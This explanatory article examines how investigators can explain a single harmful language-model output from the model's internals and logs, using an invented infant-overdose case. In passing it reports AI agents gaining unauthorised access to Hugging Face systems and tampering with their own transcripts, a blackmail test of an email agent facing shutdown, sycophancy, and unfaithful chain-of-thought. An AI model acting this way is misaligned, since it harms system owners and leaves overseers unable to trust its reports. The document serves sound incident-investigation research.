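# Explaining a single language model output from the model's internals in an incident investigation

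## What investigators ask about a single output

When a language model in public use does something harmful or strange, investigators can try to explain that output by examining the computation behind it. A per-decision mechanistic explanation describes which internal computations led the model to a particular word, number or action. The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. An incident is an event in which a model's output or action caused harm, could have caused it, or departed seriously from what its makers intended. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that the OECD uses a narrower definition, in which "incidents" are events that led to harm and "hazards"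 are events that plausibly could.

In an invented case, a pharmacy chain gives its staff a chat assistant built on an outside developer's language model. A technician asks how much of a liquid heart medicine to put on the label for an infant. The chain's software finds the manufacturer's leaflet, which lists 0.5 mL twice a day, and passes it to the model along with the question. The assistant answers "5 mL twice a day". The technician prints the label, the pharmacist on duty approves it, and the infant needs four days in hospital to recover from a tenfold overdose.

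The case is invented but plausible. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW School of Pharmacy, 2026) reports that Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found errors in the heart medication dosing advice given by OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for clinicians, including one dangerously high recommended dose. Hospital staff also make tenfold errors without AI. In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, five of the six decimal errors reported from one neonatal intensive care unit multiplied an infusion rate by ten.

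### Five questions about one label

The infant's parents, the pharmacy chain, the model's developer and a regulator would all ask why this happened, but they would mean different things.

| Question | A possible answer in the pharmacy case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The software supplied the right leaflet, the model wrote 5 for 0.5, and two people let the label through | Logs, interviews |
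| What would have prevented it? | A check of every dose against a permitted range | Reruns with changes, review of the software and of working practices |
| What did the model represent at that moment? | The leaflet's figure, a customary dose of one 5 mL teaspoon, or both | The model's internals |
| Where did the tendency come from in training? | Training texts in which 5 mL is a very common dose | Training data, comparison of model versions |
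| Who is answerable? | The pharmacist, the chain or the developer | Contracts, professional duties, law |

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three categories. System factors include training and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information that reached the model. Cognitive errors are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act; the term describes behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind. If the assistant overlooked the figure in the leaflet, that would be an error of observation. Investigators can use these labels to form hypotheses, each of which requires particular records to test.

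Even a developer with every record at hand may be unable to answer the question about training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues quote the company's tentative explanation that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might together have caused the flattery.

Disputes over who is responsible for an output often don't depend on how the model produced it. A lawsuit described in CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to safeguard people who seek health advice. A court could decide either charge without examining the model's computation. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* analyses a hypothetical case in which an AI system recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban, twice the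 right dose for the patient, and supports it with a fabricated citation. It concludes that, under current doctrine, the physician who failed to check the citation bears the primary malpractice liability. The article calls that view incomplete because it leaves out how the error arose, but the mechanism it describes, fluent text that looks like evidence, is visible in the output itself. Legal causation also has its own tests, which need not match a causal account of the model.

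### From the leaflet to the wrong digit

A language model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. For the Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Suppose the pharmacy's model treats each digit as a token. The error then occurred at a single token, where the model wrote "5" instead of the "0" that would have begun the right answer.

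The model picks each token with a forward pass, which runs the whole text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model that Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) examined in *Interpretability without actionability*, has 28 layers and lists of 3,584 numbers. Within the layers, attention components move information between token positions, for example from the leaflet to the position where the answer is forming, and other components process the information at each position. Training sets the model's weights, which determine these computations and stay fixed during ordinary use. Individual numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that tend to correspond to a concept a person can name.

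At the end of the pass the model has a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token, a step known as sampling. A setting called temperature (T) controls how far the draw may stray from the top-scoring token. For the two digits that matter in the pharmacy, with scores s₅ and s₀, the odds are

p("5") / p("0") = exp((s₅ − s₀) / T).

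Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, count a wrong token as a meaningful preference only if its score is at least 1 higher than the correct token's. At a temperature of 1, a gap of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1. If no other token had a chance, the assistant would print the overdose in about 73 runs out of 100 and the correct dose in the rest. With a gap of 5, it would print the overdose more than 99 times in 100. A single transcript therefore does not show whether the overdose was a moderately unlucky draw or nearly certain.

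Many models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Later forward passes take in these tokens, so the reasoning can influence the answer, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached that answer. The pharmacy model could write "I will use the infant dose from the leaflet" and then produce a number that depended little on the leaflet. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping such reasoning as evidence but warn that it is not always faithful to the computation.

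The chain's product has other parts besides the model. The developer or the chain writes a system prompt, which accompanies every conversation and tells the model how to behave. A retrieval step fetches documents such as the leaflet and places them in the model's input. Tools let the model take actions, perhaps looking up a patient's weight or sending text to the label printer. The code that connects these parts is called the scaffolding. A fault in any of them can cause an incident. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to an altered system prompt, which would have been slow to discover by analyzing the model's weights.

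### One output or a general tendency

Researchers on explainable AI have long distinguished local explanations, which concern one prediction, from global ones, which concern a model's overall behaviour. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that earlier work asked "Why did my model make this particular decision?", while mechanistic interpretability grew up around how a model solves a general class of problems. Incident investigators therefore ask about a particular decision using tools that researchers built largely to study general classes of problems.

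Interpretability tools can help explain a single output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". They examined this output using an attribution graph, a diagram of how active features contributed to it. Features for Dallas contributed to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Features for Dallas also promoted "Austin" more directly. The researchers describe their cases as proof that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and say that they cannot guarantee it operates elsewhere.

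Reasoning from the general pattern to a single case is just as risky. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that browses live websites and must choose each action from a list it receives. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, the model invented one that was not on the list. When the researchers scrambled the model's internal copy of the list during valid actions, the choice changed only if the list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the model had already used the same value earlier and recovered it from its own history. So although "the model reads its choice off the list" is a fair summary of the task, it is wrong for many individual steps.

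A finding that the model mishandles decimals in 2% of leaflets would make it reasonable for the pharmacy to suspect a dropped zero, but it would not establish that one harmed this infant. The developer may care more about the 2% figure because it is relevant to every future patient.

### Correlation and cause inside the model

Investigators can observe activations or intervene on them, and only intervention gives direct evidence of cause. A common tool for observation is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property of a case from the activations. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, so the information a probe finds may have played no part in producing the output.

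Basu and colleagues found the difference in a clinical setting when they gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model's answers flagged 65 of those (45%). A probe did far better, ranking a random hazardous case above a random benign one 98.2% of the time. The researchers infer that the model holds near-perfect knowledge that it fails to act on. There is some reason to doubt this, because 132 of the hazardous cases came from vignettes that a physician wrote for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A probe that had learned only to tell the two kinds of writing apart would score about 83% on the same measure.

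The researchers broke the activations into features, found 3,695 that were statistically associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to levels typical of correctly flagged cases. This corrected none of the 79 missed hazards. Those features may play no part in the model's answer, or the method may have split up the activations badly because it learned from only 400 cases. Either way, a feature's association with hazards did not predict whether changing it would change the output.

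Changing a feature and observing the output gives better evidence than finding that the feature was active. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". An investigator at the pharmacy who found a "teaspoon" feature active at the fatal digit would have only a correlation. If suppressing the feature turned the "5" into a "0", the investigator would have a case for calling it a cause. Even a successful intervention can leave much unexplained. Aghzal and colleagues could correct 85% of their model's invented actions by pushing its activations in one direction, but this also spoiled 7% of valid ones. Much of the effect disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, and they still could not say why the model invented actions.

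### Why this token, and why this patient

Even if the developer shows that the teaspoon feature inside the model drove the "5", and the intervention confirms it, the parents still do not know why the chain let a model's number reach a label without a range check, or why the pharmacist's signature failed to stop it. The reasons the company's product harmed this patient are mostly outside the model.

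A real investigation of automated dispensing in Finland supports this. The country's Safety Investigation Authority spent nearly a year investigating how a patient's prescribed medicine went missing from an order for machine-packed doses. Tiirinki and Vuorio (2026), in *Lessons learned from the safety investigation of an omitted dose-dispensed medicine*, describe hearings, a survey of pharmacy staff and a review of the supervisory authorities' work. Staff had paused the patient's medicines in the ordering system, and its vertical list made it hard to see which ones were paused. The recommendations dealt with information systems, legislation and how pharmacies share error reports. A range check in the invented pharmacy would be a similar remedy, and it would have caught the 5 mL regardless of what happened inside the model.

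The internal cause matters more once the chain asks which other patients are at risk. If a customary teaspoon dose overrode the leaflet, any medicine with an unusual dose is suspect. If the model copied the leaflet but dropped the leading zero, doses written as decimals are suspect. Tan and colleagues' main reason for examining a model's internals is that similar behaviour can have distinct internal causes. Yet an investigator could probably distinguish these two causes without doing so, by changing the leaflet's dose to 0.4 mL and running the model again. An answer of "4 mL" would point to the dropped zero, and another "5 mL" would point to the teaspoon dose.

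The central question is what tracing a model's internals can add to logs, written reasoning and reruns, which take less work and are easier to explain to outsiders. Tracing does not always produce an answer. Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists incomplete explanations and poor scaling to long, complex behaviour among the main limitations. The pharmacy error is a favourable case because it involves one wrong token with one obvious replacement. Tan and colleagues looked for such pairs in the failures of small models on four standard benchmarks, counting only those where swapping in the better token corrected the answer. They found them in 17% to 41% of cases. Mathematics had the highest share of these pairs, but many of its errors remained unexplained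 after the analysis. In one, the model had correctly calculated 1.0175 to the twentieth power as far as 1.4, then ranked 0 above the correct 1 as the next digit. The researchers suggest that explaining this error may require tracing the calculation neuron by neuron.

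## Preserving the evidence and reproducing the output

Every method for examining a model's internals starts from a forward pass over the text of the incident. Investigators can run that pass weeks later if someone has kept the exact text and model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to check a provider's work by rerunning it. The rerun has to use the same model architecture and weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed, which is the number that determines the software's "random" draws. For an assistant like the pharmacy's, the list is longer because its software assembles the model's input from several parts.

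| Record | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Token ids of the input and output | The investigator's copy may split into different tokens, so positions and activations no longer match |
| Model version and weights | The investigator examines a different model, which may not make the error |
| Adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise a model) | The base model may never have preferred the "5" |
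| System prompt | The rerun lacks instructions that shaped the answer |
| Tool results and retrieved documents | Nobody can tell whether the model misread the leaflet or received the wrong one |
| Context summaries | The rerun includes text the model no longer had, or omits text it did have |
| Sampling settings and seed | The odds of "5" against "0" stay unknown, and nobody can repeat the original draw |
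| Numerical precision and serving software | Rounding differs, and close choices can go the other way |

Text alone is an incomplete record of an output because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. For example, a vocabulary may contain "teaspoon" as one token and "tea" and "spoon" as two others. Software that converts text into tokens normally picks one split, but a model can generate the other. Logging the token ids, the numbers that stand for the tokens, shows which split the model generated.

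A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) nears that limit during a long run, its software often replaces older material with a summary. The full transcript then includes text that is no longer in the model's input at later steps. To recompute the activations behind a later action, investigators need the summary and the point at which it replaced the original text.

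Investigators also can't identify the computation from the model's name alone. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests in which some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version in how the model called tools. *NanoZK* (2026) lists things a provider could do without telling customers, such as substituting a cheaper model, storing the weights at much lower precision (quantization) or returning a saved answer. If the pharmacy chain had bought access through a reseller, the developer's own copy of the model might not be the one that produced the label.

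The chain would probably hold the conversation and the leaflet, while the provider would hold the weights, the seed and its server details. A request number logged by both would let investigators match their records.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

The same input often gives different outputs even at a temperature of zero, where the software takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which 1,000 temperature-zero runs of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on one input produced 80 different outputs.

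The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and finishes at 1,000. If it adds the numbers in two pairs instead, it gets 1,000 and 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real models use more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last few.

That order can depend on other customers, because providers process many requests together in a batch, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model divide up the work according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request arrives alone, the GPU splits its sum into two pairs to keep two processing units busy. When four requests arrive together, each unit computes whole sums, adding the numbers in sequence. The technician's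 question could therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people were using the service. Thinking Machines researchers, quoted by Willison (2025), concluded that nearly all such services are nondeterministic mainly because their load, and hence batch size, varies. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their sub-networks, the choice of sub-networks can also depend on the other requests in the batch.

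Rounding rarely changes a token, but one changed token can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then repeated them in varying batches. The two versions of a response were typically identical for the first few hundred tokens, but diverged almost immediately once a single token differed. In the pharmacy case, rounding would be unlikely to overturn a score gap of 1 between "5" and "0". But if the assistant had reasoned at length before answering, rounding could have changed the result of a near-tie between tokens early in that reasoning and led to a different dose.

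Providers can remove this variation if they accept slower output. Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and two widely used serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, now offer it. Gond and colleagues tested it with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer, and output for the whole group fell from 931 tokens a second to 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks recent tokens in a fixed order, and regenerates from the first mismatch. Zhao and colleagues instead pad each batch to a constant size during generation, which gave 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant software in their tests.

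The guarantee from padding holds only if the hardware, software version, number format and division of the model across GPUs stay the same, so a provider would have to log these too. The provider would also need to have turned on the reproducible mode before the incident. An investigator who turns it on afterwards can't recover the original rounding, which depended on other users' requests in the same batch.

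At higher temperatures, the random draws have to match too, and using the same seed may not be enough to ensure this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that some serving software, including Ollama, doesn't draw a random number when its filters leave only one candidate token. A checker that draws one anyway will use the wrong random numbers for the tokens that follow.

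### Recomputing a recorded text

Investigators can get the activations without regenerating the answer by feeding the model the recorded input and output together. The model then computes the activations for every position in one pass. Because the tokens are already fixed, rounding differences may slightly change the activations but can't change the text. The pass is also faster than generation, since the model can process many positions in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the advantage at three to five times the throughput in practice, and Gond and colleagues at one to two orders of magnitude.

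Recomputation is a useful check on the record. If the model gives a recorded token a very low score, the investigator may have the wrong weights or an incomplete prompt, or the serving software may have been at fault. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that systematically kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks. It put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English prompts. If recomputation showed that the pharmacy's model scored "0" far above the alternatives, a similar bug would be a more likely cause than anything inside the model.

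Since recomputation is possible, providers have little reason to store activations routinely. A model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion weights, 80 layers and 8,192 values per token in each layer. At two bytes per value, the activations for a text of 100,000 tokens would take up

100,000 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 131 GB.

The token ids, at four bytes each, take up 400 kB, about 1/330,000 of the space the activations take up. The weights take up 140 GB at the same precision as the activations, so storing the activations for one long text would take nearly as much space as storing the model, which the provider has to keep only once per version. The activation estimate counts just one list of values per layer, and some analyses also need intermediate results from within the layers.

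Recomputing those activations takes roughly two operations per weight per token, a multiplication and an addition:

2 × 70 billion × 100,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

Gond and colleagues measured 527 trillion operations a second for standard matrix multiplication on their GPU. At that rate, the pass would take 27 seconds of GPU time, although the weights would have to be spread over several GPUs. This estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between tokens, which would nearly double the time for a text this long. Unlike a flight recorder, which has to capture measurements that nobody can take again, a model's log can omit almost all measurements of the model's internals, because investigators can take them again as long as the weights survive.

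Some intermediate records are small enough to keep. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes logging the model's scores at each decision and estimates that this takes about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models, or about 100 MB for the 100,000-token text. The pharmacy's investigators would then have the original scores for "5" and "0", including the effects of that day's rounding, but would still have to recompute everything that led to them.

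### The records of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation that followed, in which two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days. This well-resourced team had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

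OpenAI initially gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which weren't a representative set because it had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that they covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message channel. To test this set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had written each one, and found it for 93. Other investigators could run a similar check on logs that someone else has selected.

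Even in the fuller set, most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the channel. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated the action times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, then checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

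Agents had also altered about 7% of the transcripts in places. The alterations METR found were all small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those systems read different logs from the ones METR received. The tampering might have had little effect on recomputing activations. According to METR, the agents could not see any output that was missing from the transcript, so an altered passage would still record what the model read, even where it misreported what had happened.

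The investigators could not recompute anything with the main model, however. This internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. METR could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. OpenAI had locked down the weights by July 23 and stopped all use of the model on July 25, four days before the investigators arrived. It moved the weights to restricted storage, so they presumably still exist. Containment was a sensible priority, but running recorded text through a model with no tools is much less dangerous than running the agents again, so a response plan could allow that one use under supervision.

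Both investigations therefore relied on text. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and outputs from both training and the tests. Henry (2026) writes in the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither report contains the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". Many of the questions METR had agreed to answer, such as which models took part and in what order events occurred, didn't require activations. But to judge whether agents meant to deceive people, METR could look only for intentions that the agents had put into words.

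Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. The work used roughly $400,000 in API credits. One of these AI analysts missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR also found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

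### Keeping logs and protecting users

OpenAI could share unredacted transcripts partly because they came from internal tests and not from customers' conversations. The pharmacy's logs might include an infant's name, weight and diagnosis, and the provider would hold similar details about many other patients. Nobody knows at the time which conversation will need investigating. Keeping them all exposes every patient to leaks and to later uses they never agreed to, but deleting them quickly may mean the infant's parents never get an explanation, since investigators need the text as well as the weights.

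One compromise is to delete logs on a schedule but suspend deletion when someone reports harm, subject to any minimum period the law sets. This would probably work for the pharmacy, where the overdose came to light quickly. It would have worked less well for OpenAI, because the alert that led to its investigation came on July 19 and its timeline of related activity begins on April 20. A 30-day limit would have erased the logs from the first two months.

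Another option is to divide custody. The pharmacy chain, which needs patient records anyway, could keep the conversation while the provider keeps only a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Investigators could later use the hash to check whether the chain's copy was genuine. The hash should be computed from the text and a random number, because otherwise someone could guess a short question about a dose and confirm the guess by hashing it. However, the chain could destroy its copy, and the text can't be recovered from the hash.

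Keeping activations in place of text would not solve the privacy problem, because activations carry much of the text's content. They also take up far more space. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident ledger of events from fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring, and leaves differential privacy for sensitive logs to future work. Differential privacy adds noise to data so that nobody can learn much about any one person. It suits statistics about thousands of conversations, but an investigation of one wrong digit needs the exact tokens. A ledger protects an entry only after the system has written it, and can't correct one that was false from the start.

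### Proving which model produced the output

If the developer recomputes the activations itself, the pharmacy chain has to trust that it used the right model. Karvonen and colleagues offer a statistical check for someone who has a trusted copy of the model and the seed. Many serving systems make the random draw by adding noise to each token's score and picking the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest sᵢ + T × gᵢ,

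where sᵢ is the score, T the temperature and gᵢ a noise value that the seed determines. The checker recomputes these totals and measures how far the provider's token falls short of the checker's own top choice. With matching seeds, over 98% of tokens agreed exactly. Across 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model with its weights cut to 4-bit precision from the original.

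A single token, however, usually carries too little information for a reliable verdict, and "5 mL twice a day" is only a few tokens long. The chain could test other answers from the same service and period, but these would be good evidence about the service and weaker evidence about this label. The seed is more directly useful here because it would show whether "5" had the higher score before the noise was added or was chosen only because of the noise.

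Providers can also send a compressed fingerprint of the activations with each answer, typically 5–20 bytes per token. Karvonen and colleagues designed a version that detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. A match shows that the activations correspond to the text, but not that the model chose the text, because a dishonest provider could write an answer by other means, run it through the model and fingerprint the result. Checking a fingerprint can also require access that outsiders lack. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that for TOPLOC, one leading method, the checker needs the weights and enough GPU memory to rerun the model.

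Cryptographic proofs would avoid that requirement. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, a code that binds it to those weights without disclosing them, then proves that a particular computation used them. These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model with a system called zkLLM, and 2.4 seconds to verify it. The paper's own method commits to the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but it relies on assumptions about how separable different computations are instead of zkLLM's cryptographic assumptions.

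Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, handle a 70-billion-parameter model by proving only parts of the computation. The provider divides the run into 163 chunks and commits to the activations at every boundary between them before a random draw selects which chunks it must prove. In their test, the provider proved the first and last chunks and three of the other 161, which took 1,259 seconds. If one of those 161 chunks were false, the draw would have a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of catching it, and it would take 37 independent audits of the same falsehood to reach even odds. An investigator could ask for proofs of more chunks later, up to all of them, if the provider had kept what it needed to prove them.

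The proof also applies to a special version of the model that calculates in fixed-point numbers. Like whole numbers, these give the same sum in any order, so a service that ran this version from the start would also avoid the rounding problem. When Lim and Yong compared such a version with an ordinary one, the two agreed on the top-scoring token at about 85% of positions. If the pharmacy's provider had run the ordinary version on the day, a later proof would show what the fixed-point version does with the leaflet, but would not be evidence that the original run took place. The commitment identifies only a set of weights, so someone would still have to establish that the chain's assistant was running on them.

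## Finding the decision that matters from the model's behaviour

Investigators who have the right text and weights still need to choose which token to trace. This is easy for the pharmacy's label, because the error is a single digit. It would be harder if the same chain used an agent to reorder stock overnight and the agent, during a run of 4,000 steps, cancelled every branch's standing order for an infant heart medicine. Tracing the token that confirmed the cancellation might show only that the model was following a plan it had written 1,000 steps earlier. Investigators can rerun the model from different points to look for the step at which the cancellation became likely. They may also find that the cause was outside the weights, which could make tracing unnecessary.

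### Ruling out the surrounding system

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that serving software, document stores and agent actions dominate current incidents, and that early work on AI forensics offered little help with any of them. The chain would therefore first check, without needing the model's weights, whether someone had changed the agent's system prompt, whether the ordering system had returned wrong stock figures, and whether a context summary had dropped an instruction.

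xAI blamed a fault of this kind when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X in July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a code update late on July 7 brought a set of outdated instructions back into use, and it was live for 16 hours. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that one such instruction led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones, and that xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model. The company removed the old code and published the new prompt. It didn't need Grok's internals for that, although another model might have followed the same instruction less far, so the weights probably had some part in the outcome.

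The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder case because training had changed the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) cites, among other changes, a new reward signal (a score that training uses to make some responses more likely) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because trial users liked it, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

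OpenAI softened the behaviour with a new system prompt, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. Its account mentions no examination of the model's internals. Comparing the two versions was enough to attribute the behaviour to the update, but not to identify which change in it mattered. To find out, OpenAI could train several versions, each with one change left out, and compare how much they flatter users. This would be far more expensive than a rollback, but it would still test only the models' behaviour.

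### Reading the written reasoning

If the surrounding system passes these checks, the chain of thought is the easiest place to find hypotheses. The stock agent might have written, "This recall notice covers the product, so I should cancel the orders." An investigator can read that in seconds and then test whether the notice affected the decision.

Many studies have found that written reasoning leaves out causes of a model's output. In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason with reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. Reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to do the task, according to work that *Legibility is Not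 Interpretability* (2026) reviews, but models can keep writing long after their answer is fixed. On this evidence, the stock agent's notes deserve more trust than a sentence of reasoning before the pharmacy's "5 mL", since a model can copy a dose from a leaflet without writing anything first.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stuck to a source supplied with the task, as the pharmacy's assistant should have stuck to the leaflet. With sources the models tended to resist, Claude Sonnet argued in 65.1% of its reasoning traces that the source was misinformation, then departed from it in the answer. A pharmacist reading such a trace would at least learn that the model had rejected the leaflet. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure and then depart from it without comment, which would give the pharmacist no warning. DeepSeek-V3 was the most faithful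 of the three, with 81.3% of its traces classed as faithful.

A model's reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer when no one has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used prompts from real conversations. One prompt asked a model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in 30 of 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in 4 of 30.

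### Questioning the model

Investigators can also stop the recorded run just after the harmful act, add a question and let the model answer. METR could not do this in the Hugging Face investigation because it had no access to the main model. The chain could ask its agent why it cancelled the orders, though the reply would be newly generated text rather than a report stored when it cancelled them.

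The way an investigator phrases a question can change the model's answer. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson investigated several kinds of questionable behaviour in open models. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking had read a file containing a secret number. According to a reader's summary of the results, the model called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked in a continuation of its own run, and never when asked about the same act in the third person.

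Models are also poor at naming what influenced them. Karvonen and colleagues took cases in which a user's opinion or a planted hint had changed a model's answer, then asked the model why it gave that answer. Qwen3-8B named the true cause in 1% of the cases with a user's opinion and 9% of those with a hint. A much larger Qwen model named it in 0% and 38%. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the transcripts as an outsider, attributed the answer to the user's opinion every time, including when the opinion had made no difference.

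Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data, so the study gives no evidence that training brings out private access a model might have to its own workings. An investigator should therefore give the stock agent's explanation about as much weight as a guess by another model that had read the record.

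### Rerunning from successive points

The investigators test these guesses by resampling. They restore the agent's input as it stood at some point in the record and let the model continue from there many times, using a copy of the ordering system so that no real orders change. They then count how often the model cancels the medicine.

Suppose it does so in 5% of reruns that start just before step 2,600 and in 70% of those that start just after it. At that step the agent opened a folder of six supplier documents. The two rates have a simple relationship, since the earlier one is an average over everything the agent might have done at that step:

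rate before = sum over possible steps of (chance of the step × rate after it).

If the agent cancels 70% of the time when it opens the folder, it can open the folder at that step in at most about 7% (0.05 / 0.70) of the earlier reruns. Opening it was therefore unusual, and the investigators may also want to know why the agent did so.

Rerunning the model 50 times from each of 4,000 steps would take 200,000 reruns. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* suggests something like a binary search for long runs, in which investigators test the middle step, keep the half in which the rate rises, and repeat. Twelve rounds, or about 600 reruns, would narrow 4,000 steps to one. This works well only if most of the rise happens in one place. The post also notes that investigators need snapshots of the file system as well as the messages, and may need a language model to imitate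 outside services that have since changed.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, applied resampling to a well-known test in which an email agent learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. They collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and reran each model 100 times from every sentence of its reasoning. Models often restated an idea after the researchers removed it, so they kept resampling until it stayed out. They then measured the idea's effect by how far the outcomes had shifted:

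D = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)),

where P(a) is the share of reruns ending in outcome a without the idea and Q(a) is the share with it.

Sentences in which the models put their own survival first scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two possible outcomes, a change from 50% to 54% would score about 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. The reruns gave little support to the idea that a wish to survive drove the behaviour, though someone reading the transcripts might well have blamed it. The researchers do not rule it out, because a model's internal representations may not match its text.

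Reruns can also show that a model made a decision before the sentence announcing it. When Macar and colleagues had a model screen job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own on the decision, because the earlier reasoning had already determined it.

Sometimes no single step is decisive. The same researchers took reasoning that a hint had influenced but that never mentioned the hint, and gave successively longer portions of it to a model that had not seen the hint. The model's chance of giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually. The word "Wait", which often marks a model reconsidering, appeared 30% less often in the hinted reasoning. A binary search would settle on one sentence in such reasoning even though the influence was spread over many. Resampling also takes a lot of computation, since 100 reruns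 from each sentence of a 100-sentence trace would require 10,000 partial responses.

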